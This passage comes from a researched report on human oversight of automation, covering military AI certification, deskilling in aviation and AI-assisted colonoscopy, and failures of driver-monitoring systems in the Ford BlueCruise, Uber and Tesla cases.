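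Changing the mix of objects can have a similar effect even if the software recognises each type as well as before. Suppose a program flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95 per cent of its flags are correct. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is military, it will correctly flag an average of 0.95 vehicles in every 100 and wrongly flag 4.95, so only about one flag in six is correct. An operator told that the program was "95 per cent accurate" would expect far more of its flags to be correct.

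ARI proposes that the US Congress require AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. A system would have to meet standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. A standard document, called a model card, would list its tests, its training data, the known ways it fails and the uses it is suitable for. The group argues that brittle or opaque software is a design problem that operators can't repair, and that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed once it is in service.

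The timing is the best part of the proposal, because a buyer has the most influence before signing. If the early Maven had come with a model card listing where its images came from, a commander in Europe would have been warned not to rely on it. Car makers already define the conditions in which a system is designed to work, called its operational design domain. A model card could set similar limits for a weapon if commanders had to consult it before sending the weapon somewhere new.

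Certification is weaker against an enemy who adapts. ARI itself cites experiments in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software classify it as a speed limit sign. An opponent will look for tricks that testers didn't try. Software also changes after the contract. When Maven's developers added images of Ukraine, the earlier test results no longer applied to the program analysts were using, so a certificate would need renewing after each major update. That would slow down the corrections that make a system fit for a new theatre, and a wartime commander might reasonably prefer an improved program with incomplete tests to a certified one that can't recognise objects there.

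## Loss of skill

A supervisor who knows which failures to expect from a machine still needs the skill to handle them. Bainbridge thought supervisors lose this skill because they rarely use it. But people use "deskilling" to describe three different problems.

Decay is the gradual loss of a skill a person once had. A captain who navigated by radio beacons early in his career and then used a computer for twenty years may have forgotten how to keep track of his position without it. Failure to acquire a skill means never learning it, as with a first officer who trained with the computer from the start. A skill can also decline across a whole profession even if nobody who learned it forgets it. If 5 per cent of pilots retire each year, and their replacements never learned to navigate by beacon, half the profession lacks the skill after ten years.

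A refresher course can restore a skill that has decayed, but someone who never learned it needs full training. Researchers who test the same people twice can detect decay, but they will miss the decline that occurs when people who never learned the skill replace them.

### Hand skills and thinking skills

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees could still handle the controls well, but they had forgotten much of the procedure. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled many such experiments on different tasks and also found that people lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones.

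Airline pilots fly often, but mostly with the automation on. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8 per cent of the time on autopilot and 15 to 23 per cent of the time by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing, and in one of the two hand-flying conditions they missed 38 per cent of the assigned speeds.

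The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight management computer, which follows the route and displays it on a map. All but one could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged where to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

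The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and made three instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong. But when an altimeter failed, five never compared it with the working ones, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed sensors were blocked, the fault that began the Air France 447 accident, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times.

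About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots retain their navigation skills if they keep following the flight while the computer navigates. That is plausible, but easily distracted pilots may also be worse navigators to begin with.

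Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. All 16 said they had been well trained in beacon navigation and none still practised it, which makes decay more likely than failure to learn. A normal co-pilot would have caught some of the errors.

Some thinking skills may last longer than others. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed more prone to decay than predicting and planning. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work seemed to fade more easily than other knowledge, so a pilot returning from a long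 break may need to relearn the automation as well as manual flying. The groups were small, and time away did not explain all the differences.

### The colonoscopy studies

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this rate to study 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

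The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the software in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed at that time could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The fall remained after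 Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they lacked the data to adjust for some other factors, such as how long the doctors spent looking.

An analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. But in Poland, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would explain both low figures. The researchers suggest instead that the trials overstated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had made doctors worse in the unassisted examinations used for comparison. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

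Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less carefully when none appears, but can still search well if she makes the effort.

Two other studies found no decline. From 2021 to 2023, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre where half the examination rooms had the software. Detection in the rooms without it did not fall, but the doctors' growing experience over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

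*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. But the three of them with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, and the increase almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

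The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The study also had no comparison group, and its measure leaves out the smallest growths. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once the software is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital whose software suddenly failed, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would have been using AI until recently.

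In a December 2025 reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. That description seems right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in their study.

### Drivers and weapon operators

Researchers do not yet know how much skill drivers lose through partial automation. Victor's test-track drives lasted half an hour and Beggiato's study of cruise control lasted two months, both too short to reveal a gradual loss. Most owners also still steer by hand in towns and on small roads. If drivers resemble pilots, they will keep their ability to steer and brake but will be more likely to lose the ability to spot trouble early, such as noticing that traffic far ahead is bunching up. New drivers who learn in a car that keeps its own distance from traffic may never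 develop that skill.

Some evidence of skill loss comes from route-finding. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that, among 50 regular drivers, those who had used satellite navigation most had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that heavier use was associated with a steeper decline. The follow-up sample was very small, and drivers who get lost rarely face an emergency.

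There is even less public evidence on weapon operators, partly because armed forces seldom publish crews' test scores. Research on pilots suggests that operators would still work the console competently while getting worse at questioning what it displays. But pilots and doctors practise their skills every working day, whereas an air defence crew may never fire at a real target. The crew's skill depends almost entirely on training, so failing to acquire it may be a bigger problem than losing it.

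### When rarer failures make things worse

In the earlier example of a process plant, a more reliable control system reduced accidents even though its operator was out of practice. A more reliable system can also increase accidents, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Failures per 100,000 hours | Share the operator doesn't rescue | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
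| 50 | 15% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 |

After each of the first two improvements to the machine, there are more accidents than at the start, because the operator's skill falls faster than the failure rate. In the last row the operator no longer catches any failures, yet accidents are at their lowest. An operator can't miss more than 100 per cent of failures, so one who starts by missing 5 per cent can get at most 20 times worse. A machine that fails less than a twentieth as often as before is therefore safer even if the operator has lost all skill. The dangerous stage is in between, when failures are too rare to keep operators in practice but operators still have to step in fairly often.

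Practice can help at that stage. If it kept the share at 20 per cent in the third row, there would be 2 accidents instead of 6, the same gain as making the machine five times more reliable. But practising on the job can also cause accidents. If operators worked by hand for 1,000 of the 100,000 hours and caused one accident in that time, the total would be about 3, still half the number without practice. If they caused five, the total would be about 7, and they would do better to leave the machine on and practise in a simulator.

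### Manual practice, simulators and tests

The main official guidance for airlines is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). It makes every pilot responsible for knowing the aircraft's current and intended path and for being "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft". It recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary passenger flights and keep their training consistent with how their crews actually fly. The guidance is advisory, so an airline may meet the underlying training rules in another way.

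Manual flying on ordinary flights is cheap and realistic practice, but it may exercise the wrong skills. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp. Only two also switched off the flight director's steering bars, and none practised navigating without the computer. The skill they practised most, controlling the aircraft by hand, was therefore the one they were least likely to forget. Casner and colleagues thought that following the flight director by hand was probably not enough even to maintain the skill of reading the instruments. An airline that takes the FAA's guidance seriously should also have pilots work out their position and next step themselves, then check the answer against the computer.

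Simulators let crews practise failures that would be too dangerous to stage in flight. Yet pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three failures in Casner's study no better than the others. With only 16 pilots, this is weak evidence, but the researchers reasonably suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. A pilot who knows that a session will include an airspeed failure doesn't have to work out what is wrong. Sessions would probably teach more if the faults varied and came without notice. Pilots may not need an expensive simulator to practise thinking skills, as there is good evidence that programs on an ordinary computer can help maintain them.

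Regular testing can reveal a loss of skill that the person hasn't noticed, provided it measures performance without the machine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to record results with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. If the software does raise detection by 8 percentage points, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about eight more of every 100 patients. Simulation avoids these misses. Practising on patients without AI may add few misses for experienced doctors like those in Norway, who found no more polyps with AI than without it.

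An announced test shows how well people can perform when they try, which may be better than how they perform on an ordinary day. Many countries don't even test drivers again after they get a licence, unless age or an offence requires it.

### Skills worth giving up

Practice takes time that people could spend on something else, and they don't need to keep every skill. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". When AI scans every frame of bowel video for small growths, the doctor can pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing, working badly or misleading them.

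People can safely give up a skill if they won't suddenly need it when the machine fails, because a backup takes over, the work can stop safely, or there is time to fetch someone who still has the skill. Drivers used to learn to pump the brakes on slippery roads, and anti-lock brakes now do this for them. If the anti-lock system fails, a warning light normally comes on and the ordinary brakes still work, so little is lost. A driver using partial automation can't safely give up the skill of watching for hazards, because when the car misses one she has to act within seconds.

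A skill that seems dispensable can also become necessary again. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made it pointless, and brought it back in 2015 amid concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The Navy could do that because some people still knew how to navigate by the stars. One officer or doctor can forget a skill without much harm if colleagues keep it up, but if everyone in the profession forgets it, no one is left to teach it.

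## Keeping a driver's attention on the road

A driver who has kept her skills can use them only if she notices that the car has missed something. People who supervise a car tend to look away, so manufacturers install driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and warn her if she isn't. The software can't measure attention directly, so it infers it from the driver's hands, head or eyes, and it did so incorrectly in two fatal crashes in 2024.

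### What the sensors can and cannot detect

Many cars measure torque, the twisting force a driver applies to the steering wheel, and display a warning if the sensor detects none for a set time. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, that time is 15 seconds. A driver who holds the wheel lightly may get a false warning, and hanging a weight on the rim may prevent the warning altogether. Tesla's Autopilot relied on torque in 2016, when a Model S driver died after hitting a lorry near Williston, Florida. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

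Other cars have a touch sensor in the steering wheel's rim, which can detect a hand that applies no force. But neither kind of sensor can detect when a driver with both hands on the wheel is reading a message in her lap.

A camera can measure more directly whether the driver is watching the road. It usually uses infrared light so that it works at night. Software locates the face, estimates the head's direction from features such as the eyes and nose, and estimates the direction of gaze from the pupils. If sunglasses hide the eyes, the software may have to rely on the head's direction alone, and people often glance down without moving their heads. Ford's software then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the centre screen, and counts only the windscreen as attentive.

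In the Mach-E, the camera's estimate of gaze direction can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. At 36 inches from the driver's eyes, that is an error of 2.6 inches, small enough to distinguish the windscreen from the centre screen. At 100 metres the error is about 7 metres, or two lanes, so the camera can't distinguish a driver looking at a stopped car from one looking at the empty lane next to it. The 21 drivers who hit an object on Volvo's test track were looking straight at it, so even a perfect measurement of gaze wouldn't show that a driver had understood what she saw.

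A timer turns the gaze data into warnings. When Ford's 5 seconds run out, the driver gets a message and a chime. If he is looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime follows 3 seconds later. The system gives a continuous sound and a vibration before braking the car. Some manufacturers add a lockout, which temporarily stops a driver who ignores repeated warnings from using the system.

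In road tests by the AAA in 2022, cars that monitored the driver with a camera warned an inattentive driver about 50 seconds earlier, on average, than cars that relied on the steering wheel.

### Six glances in San Antonio

Data that the car sent to Ford show that the driver in San Antonio got an alert for looking away from the road 29 seconds before the impact and another 8 seconds before it, but none after that. Each alert meant that he had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds. Both times he looked back at the road, which ended the alert, but within 3 seconds of the second one he was looking at the navigation screen again.

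The car's monitoring module recorded the driver's gaze five times a second for the final 5 seconds. One passage of the NTSB's report says he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in that time. But the glances listed later in the report add up to 5 seconds only if he looked at the road for 1 second in total, so 0.4 seconds was probably his longest single look.

Ford's timer reset to zero whenever the driver looked at the windscreen for 0.2 seconds. AttenD, an algorithm that Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström developed in Sweden, instead gives the driver a buffer of 2 seconds. The buffer drains while he looks away. When he looks back at the road, it starts to refill at the same rate after a delay of 0.1 seconds, which allows his eyes to refocus. If the buffer reaches zero, the software classifies him as distracted. The table applies both rules to the San Antonio record, assuming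 that the buffer was full at the start.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Ford's timer at the end (alert at 5) | AttenD buffer at the end (distracted at 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Navigation screen | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Navigation screen | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Navigation screen | 1.0 | 0 |
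| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 0.1 |

Ford's timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. Under that rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without getting a warning, with his eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time.

Such short looks do little to help drivers spot hazards. In a laboratory experiment that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only one scene in 100 contained a hazard, they missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious hazards.

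AttenD would have classified the driver as distracted 2.3 seconds before the impact, when he was about 250 feet from the Honda. A warning at that point might not have prevented the crash. If he had taken 1.5 seconds to react, hard braking in the remaining 0.8 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 14 mph, though he might have managed to swerve. The warning would have come earlier if his previous glances had already drained the buffer.

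The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for buyers, also counts accumulated time looking away. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, or once shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. Only a 2-second look at the road restarts the count. The 3-second limit would have triggered the driver's second alert at least 2 seconds earlier. The 10-second rule might have produced another alert, depending on whether he then looked at the road for 2 seconds at a stretch. Ford's data don't show whether he did.

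The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. (The period is actually a little longer, because the glance that triggered the first alert began at least 34 seconds before the crash.) The agency attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise. It also thought the Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol was about four times the Texas limit, might have stopped in the lane because he was drunk.

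Accumulating timers can warn drivers who are looking away for good reasons. AttenD allows a second for mirrors and the speedometer before the buffer starts to drain, but a driver checking a busy slip road may need longer. If the warnings often come when she is driving well, she will learn to ignore them, as people do with other false alarms.

### A phone in the line of sight

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Ford Mach-E was driving in hands-free mode through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved round them and crashed into the barriers. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius's driver, who was standing beside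 the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out. As in San Antonio, neither the Ford nor its driver had braked.

The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the state's limit of 0.08, and a laboratory also found cannabis in her blood. She received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the impact. Throughout the last 5 seconds, the monitoring software recorded her eyes on the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

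A photograph the camera took 2 seconds before the crash suggests why. She was sitting upright with her eyes open, and her left hand was holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The camera sits on the steering column and points up at the driver's face, so it can't capture what is between the wheel and the windscreen. It measures the direction of her gaze, which is the same whether she is looking at a phone or at the road beyond it.

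In November 2024 investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. A man sat as the driver had sat and looked at a series of targets while the investigators read off the zone the software assigned. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, the software correctly assigned his gaze to the instrument panel. When he held up a phone, upright or sideways, and looked at it, the software assigned his gaze to the windscreen.

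The test shows only that she could have used a phone without getting a warning. The police couldn't download her phone's data, and her records show no call or text at that moment. Detecting a phone held near the top of the wheel requires a camera with a different view, or software that recognises the position of the hands. Euro NCAP's tests include phones held there.

Phone detection would not have addressed the Philadelphia driver's alcohol impairment. Ford designed this camera system to detect only distraction. A separate feature checks a person's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the person is steering. In 2021 Congress told regulators to require impairment detection in new cars and set a deadline of November 2024, which NHTSA missed. The NTSB said the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was alcohol impairment and distraction, and it attributed the distraction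 to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit that speed as contributing factors.

### Speed, braking and Ford's explanation

In Philadelphia the Ford's radar and camera identified a stationary vehicle ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact. The software gave that detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to brake at high speed in the dark for a stationary vehicle. It also said the rest of the industry was similarly cautious about false detections.

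That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Ford's braking was unusually poor. But if the brakes can't be relied on at 72 mph, there is a strong case for not letting the automation drive that fast through roadworks. If nothing had blocked her view, the driver could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. That distance would have given her about 5 seconds at her actual speed and 7.9 seconds at the speed limit.

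The Mach-E has a form of cruise control that reads speed limit signs, but BlueCruise can run without it. Even when it is on, the driver can set it up to 20 mph over the limit, which would have allowed 65 mph in Philadelphia. The car will hold 113 mph in hands-required mode.

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change new vehicles so that driver monitoring detects accumulated short glances away from the road and phones in the line of sight, speed control prevents excessive speeding, and BlueCruise does not run with automatic emergency braking switched off. The last change wouldn't have prevented either crash, because automatic emergency braking was on in both cars. The NTSB has more hope for a recent federal standard for automatic braking, which covers stationary vehicles, motorway speeds and darkness.

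The NTSB asked for replies to the letters within 90 days, by 13 July. It can only make recommendations, so neither Ford nor the regulators have to follow them.

### A professional with nobody watching

Even a person whose only job is to watch an automated car may look away from the road. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber was developing as a self-driving taxi hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was paying Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software made a mistake, but a television programme was streaming on her phone. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, she looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

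The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other.

A camera in the car recorded Vasquez, but no alert sounded when she looked away, and her managers rarely reviewed the video. Some months earlier Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so there was no colleague to notice the phone. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's ineffective oversight among the contributing factors. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years' probation.

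She stopped watching a system that nearly always worked, even though she had training, a salary and a written rule against phones. Ordinary drivers lack these advantages. A driver who buys a Level 2 car has no employer, so the monitoring software is the only supervision he gets.

### Tesla's recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had studied 467 crashes and found 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall.

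The remedy was a software update that left the sensors unchanged. It made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autopilot's steering away from motorways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It had learned of 20 further crashes in cars that already had the update, and it objected that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among 2 million cars don't show that the update failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The objection about reversibility is stronger, because the drivers most likely to switch off a safeguard are the ones it is meant for.

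Drivers have continued to evade the monitoring. In September 2026 Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi called on federal regulators to act against misuse of Autopilot and FSD (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). NBC News had collected videos of Tesla drivers who seemed to be asleep in moving cars, 43 of them according to the headline of Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026). Some owners had blocked the cabin camera with a folded banknote or put on sunglasses to confuse it, according to a Vietnamese news report on the congressman's letter (Soha, *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*).

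The forty-three videos suggest that a driver can sleep long enough to be filmed before the car intervenes, though a few may be staged. There are too few videos to show how common this is among millions of drivers.

### Ratings and rules

American buyers can consult safeguard ratings from the IIHS, which published its first assessment, covering 14 partial automation systems, in March 2024. It checked, among other things, whether a car detects that the driver is looking elsewhere or holding an object like a phone, and how quickly it escalates its warnings. It rated 11 systems poor, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD. One system, from Lexus, was rated acceptable, and none was rated good. The ratings cover only the safeguards, and the IIHS had no evidence that cars with better safeguards crash less.

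European rules go further by requiring every new car sold in the EU since July 2026 to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether or not any automation is on. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come after about 3.5 seconds, compared with Ford's 5. Euro NCAP's tests are stricter, but manufacturers can ignore them if they are willing to lose points.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to Level 2 systems in Europe and other countries that have adopted it. It requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement, escalate its warnings and stop if the driver doesn't respond. After serious or repeated lapses, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car. Tesla's FSD has since won approval in Europe, based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, according to Popa. Outsiders therefore can't check how well its monitoring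 performed in the tests.

The United States has no equivalent. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a performance standard for driver monitoring with SAE International, but NHTSA says SAE International showed little interest. NHTSA continued its own research and presented some first results in November 2025. The NTSB has now replaced its old request with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that adds up short glances, recognises a phone in the line of sight and gives alerts timed to keep eyes-off-road time short.

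It also asks the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that set a maximum speed for each system based on what its sensors and brakes can handle. This seems more useful than the other request for drivers like the one in Philadelphia, because no warning was likely to make that driver alert.

### Texting and drowsiness

Tesla was loosening its driver monitoring while the NTSB was asking for stricter monitoring. In December 2025, an X user asked Elon Musk whether the latest version of FSD let drivers text, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). A month earlier, he had told shareholders that texting was what people really wanted to do in the car, and that Tesla would look at the safety statistics before allowing it. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state, and the Model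 Y's manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

Musk argues that the warnings should be loosened because strict monitoring backfires. In his account, a driver determined to text turns FSD off to stop the warnings, steers with her knees while she texts, and then turns it back on, which is less safe than leaving it on.

He may well be right about that driver, but a change in the software affects everyone. Suppose an hour of attentive driving with FSD carries a risk of 1 unit, an hour of texting with FSD on carries 4, and an hour of texting while steering by hand carries 10. A driver who supervises properly for 99 hours and switches FSD off to text for one has a total risk of 109. If the car lets her text with FSD on, and she still texts for one hour, her total falls to 103. If she texts for four of the 100 hours because the car now allows it, her total rises to 112. With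 these invented figures, the change increases her risk if she texts more than three times as much as before. People who never texted at the wheel may also start.

Alexandra Mueller of the IIHS made a related objection to Rogelberg. Any safety assessment of a Level 2 system assumes that the driver is supervising it, so its results no longer apply once the driver is texting.

Tesla could settle the argument with an experiment. It could give the looser warnings to a random half of its cars, keep the strict ones in the rest, and count all crashes in both groups, including those with FSD off. Cabin cameras could measure how much people texted in each mode. Comparing only the hours with FSD on would miss the drivers Musk is worried about. Comparing drivers who text with drivers who don't would mislead, because people may choose to text on quiet roads.

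The experiment would have to be large. If cars have one serious crash per million miles, detecting a 10 per cent difference would take about 1,600 crashes, or 1.6 billion miles, in each group. That is feasible for a fleet of Tesla's size. But someone independent would need to see the data, and Tesla's record on disclosure is poor. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's web page for its inquiry into FSD in poor visibility were either fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

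Tesla has applied the same reasoning to tired drivers. When some of its cars detect drowsiness, they display a message telling the driver to stay focused with FSD. In a 2025 letter to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, warned that such messages could encourage drowsy or impaired people to switch on a system that requires an alert driver. She asked how Tesla reconciled the messages with manuals that told FSD drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. Krishnamoorthi raised the same complaint a year later.

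A drowsy driver may be safer with FSD than without it for the next few minutes, because it will keep her in her lane. But supervising gives her less to do than driving, so she may fall asleep sooner. She would be safest if she stopped, and a message telling her to take a break would avoid the problem.

### Do the warnings improve responses to hazards?

There is decent evidence that warnings change what drivers do with their hands and eyes. In one IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and on average got an initial warning to put their hands on the wheel every 3.2 miles. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated fell by 64 per cent. But the drivers had also partly learned the timing, and the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off again once a warning had stopped.

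Shorter glances away from the road should help in principle. In a simulator experiment that Horrey and Wickens reported in 2007, a hazard appeared just as drivers looked back at the road. Drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. At 74.7 mph, a car travels 55 feet in the extra half second. These drivers were steering by hand, though, and someone supervising an automated car may respond more slowly even after a short glance because he expects the car to act.

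The third Volvo experiment is the closest thing to a direct test. In it, reminders to keep hands on the wheel made no clear difference to the number of crashes. Each group had only 30 drivers, so the reminders could have cut the crash rate by about 15 percentage points or raised it by nearly 30. The reminders also concerned hands, so the result is weak evidence about cameras that track eyes. A better test would randomly assign drivers to different gaze timers, let them use the car for some weeks, and then surprise them with a dummy vehicle on a closed road.

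Until someone does that, the San Antonio record is one of the few detailed accounts of what a warning achieves. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for the last 12 seconds. The second alert sounded 8 seconds before the crash, and the driver looked up when the Honda was about 290 yards ahead. At that distance he may not have been able to tell that it had stopped. The software detected that he was looking at the windscreen and ended the alert, and he went back to the map. If the alert had continued until he had watched the road for 2 seconds, as Euro NCAP's count requires, he would have had a better chance of seeing the gap close.

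## Handing control back to the driver, or sharing it

After an alert gets a driver to look up, she still has to work out what is happening, decide what to do and get the car under control. In a Level 2 car she may have to do this at any moment, with or without an alert. In a Level 3 car she is allowed to read until the takeover request comes, so the designers have to give her enough time to return to driving.

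### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone at 120 km/h when her Level 3 car signals that it can't handle the roadworks ahead. She has to notice the signal, look up, and work out which lane closes, how far away the barriers are and whether another car is coming up beside her. Then she has to choose between braking and changing lanes, get her hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, and act. After that she has to stabilise the car, because her first steering movements may be clumsy. Some of these steps overlap, since she can put the phone down while she looks at the road.

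Most researchers measure take-over time up to the driver's first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the interval between the request, or the event that makes a takeover necessary, and the driver's intervention. Researchers commonly count an intervention once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, and she can do either while knowing very little about the traffic around her.

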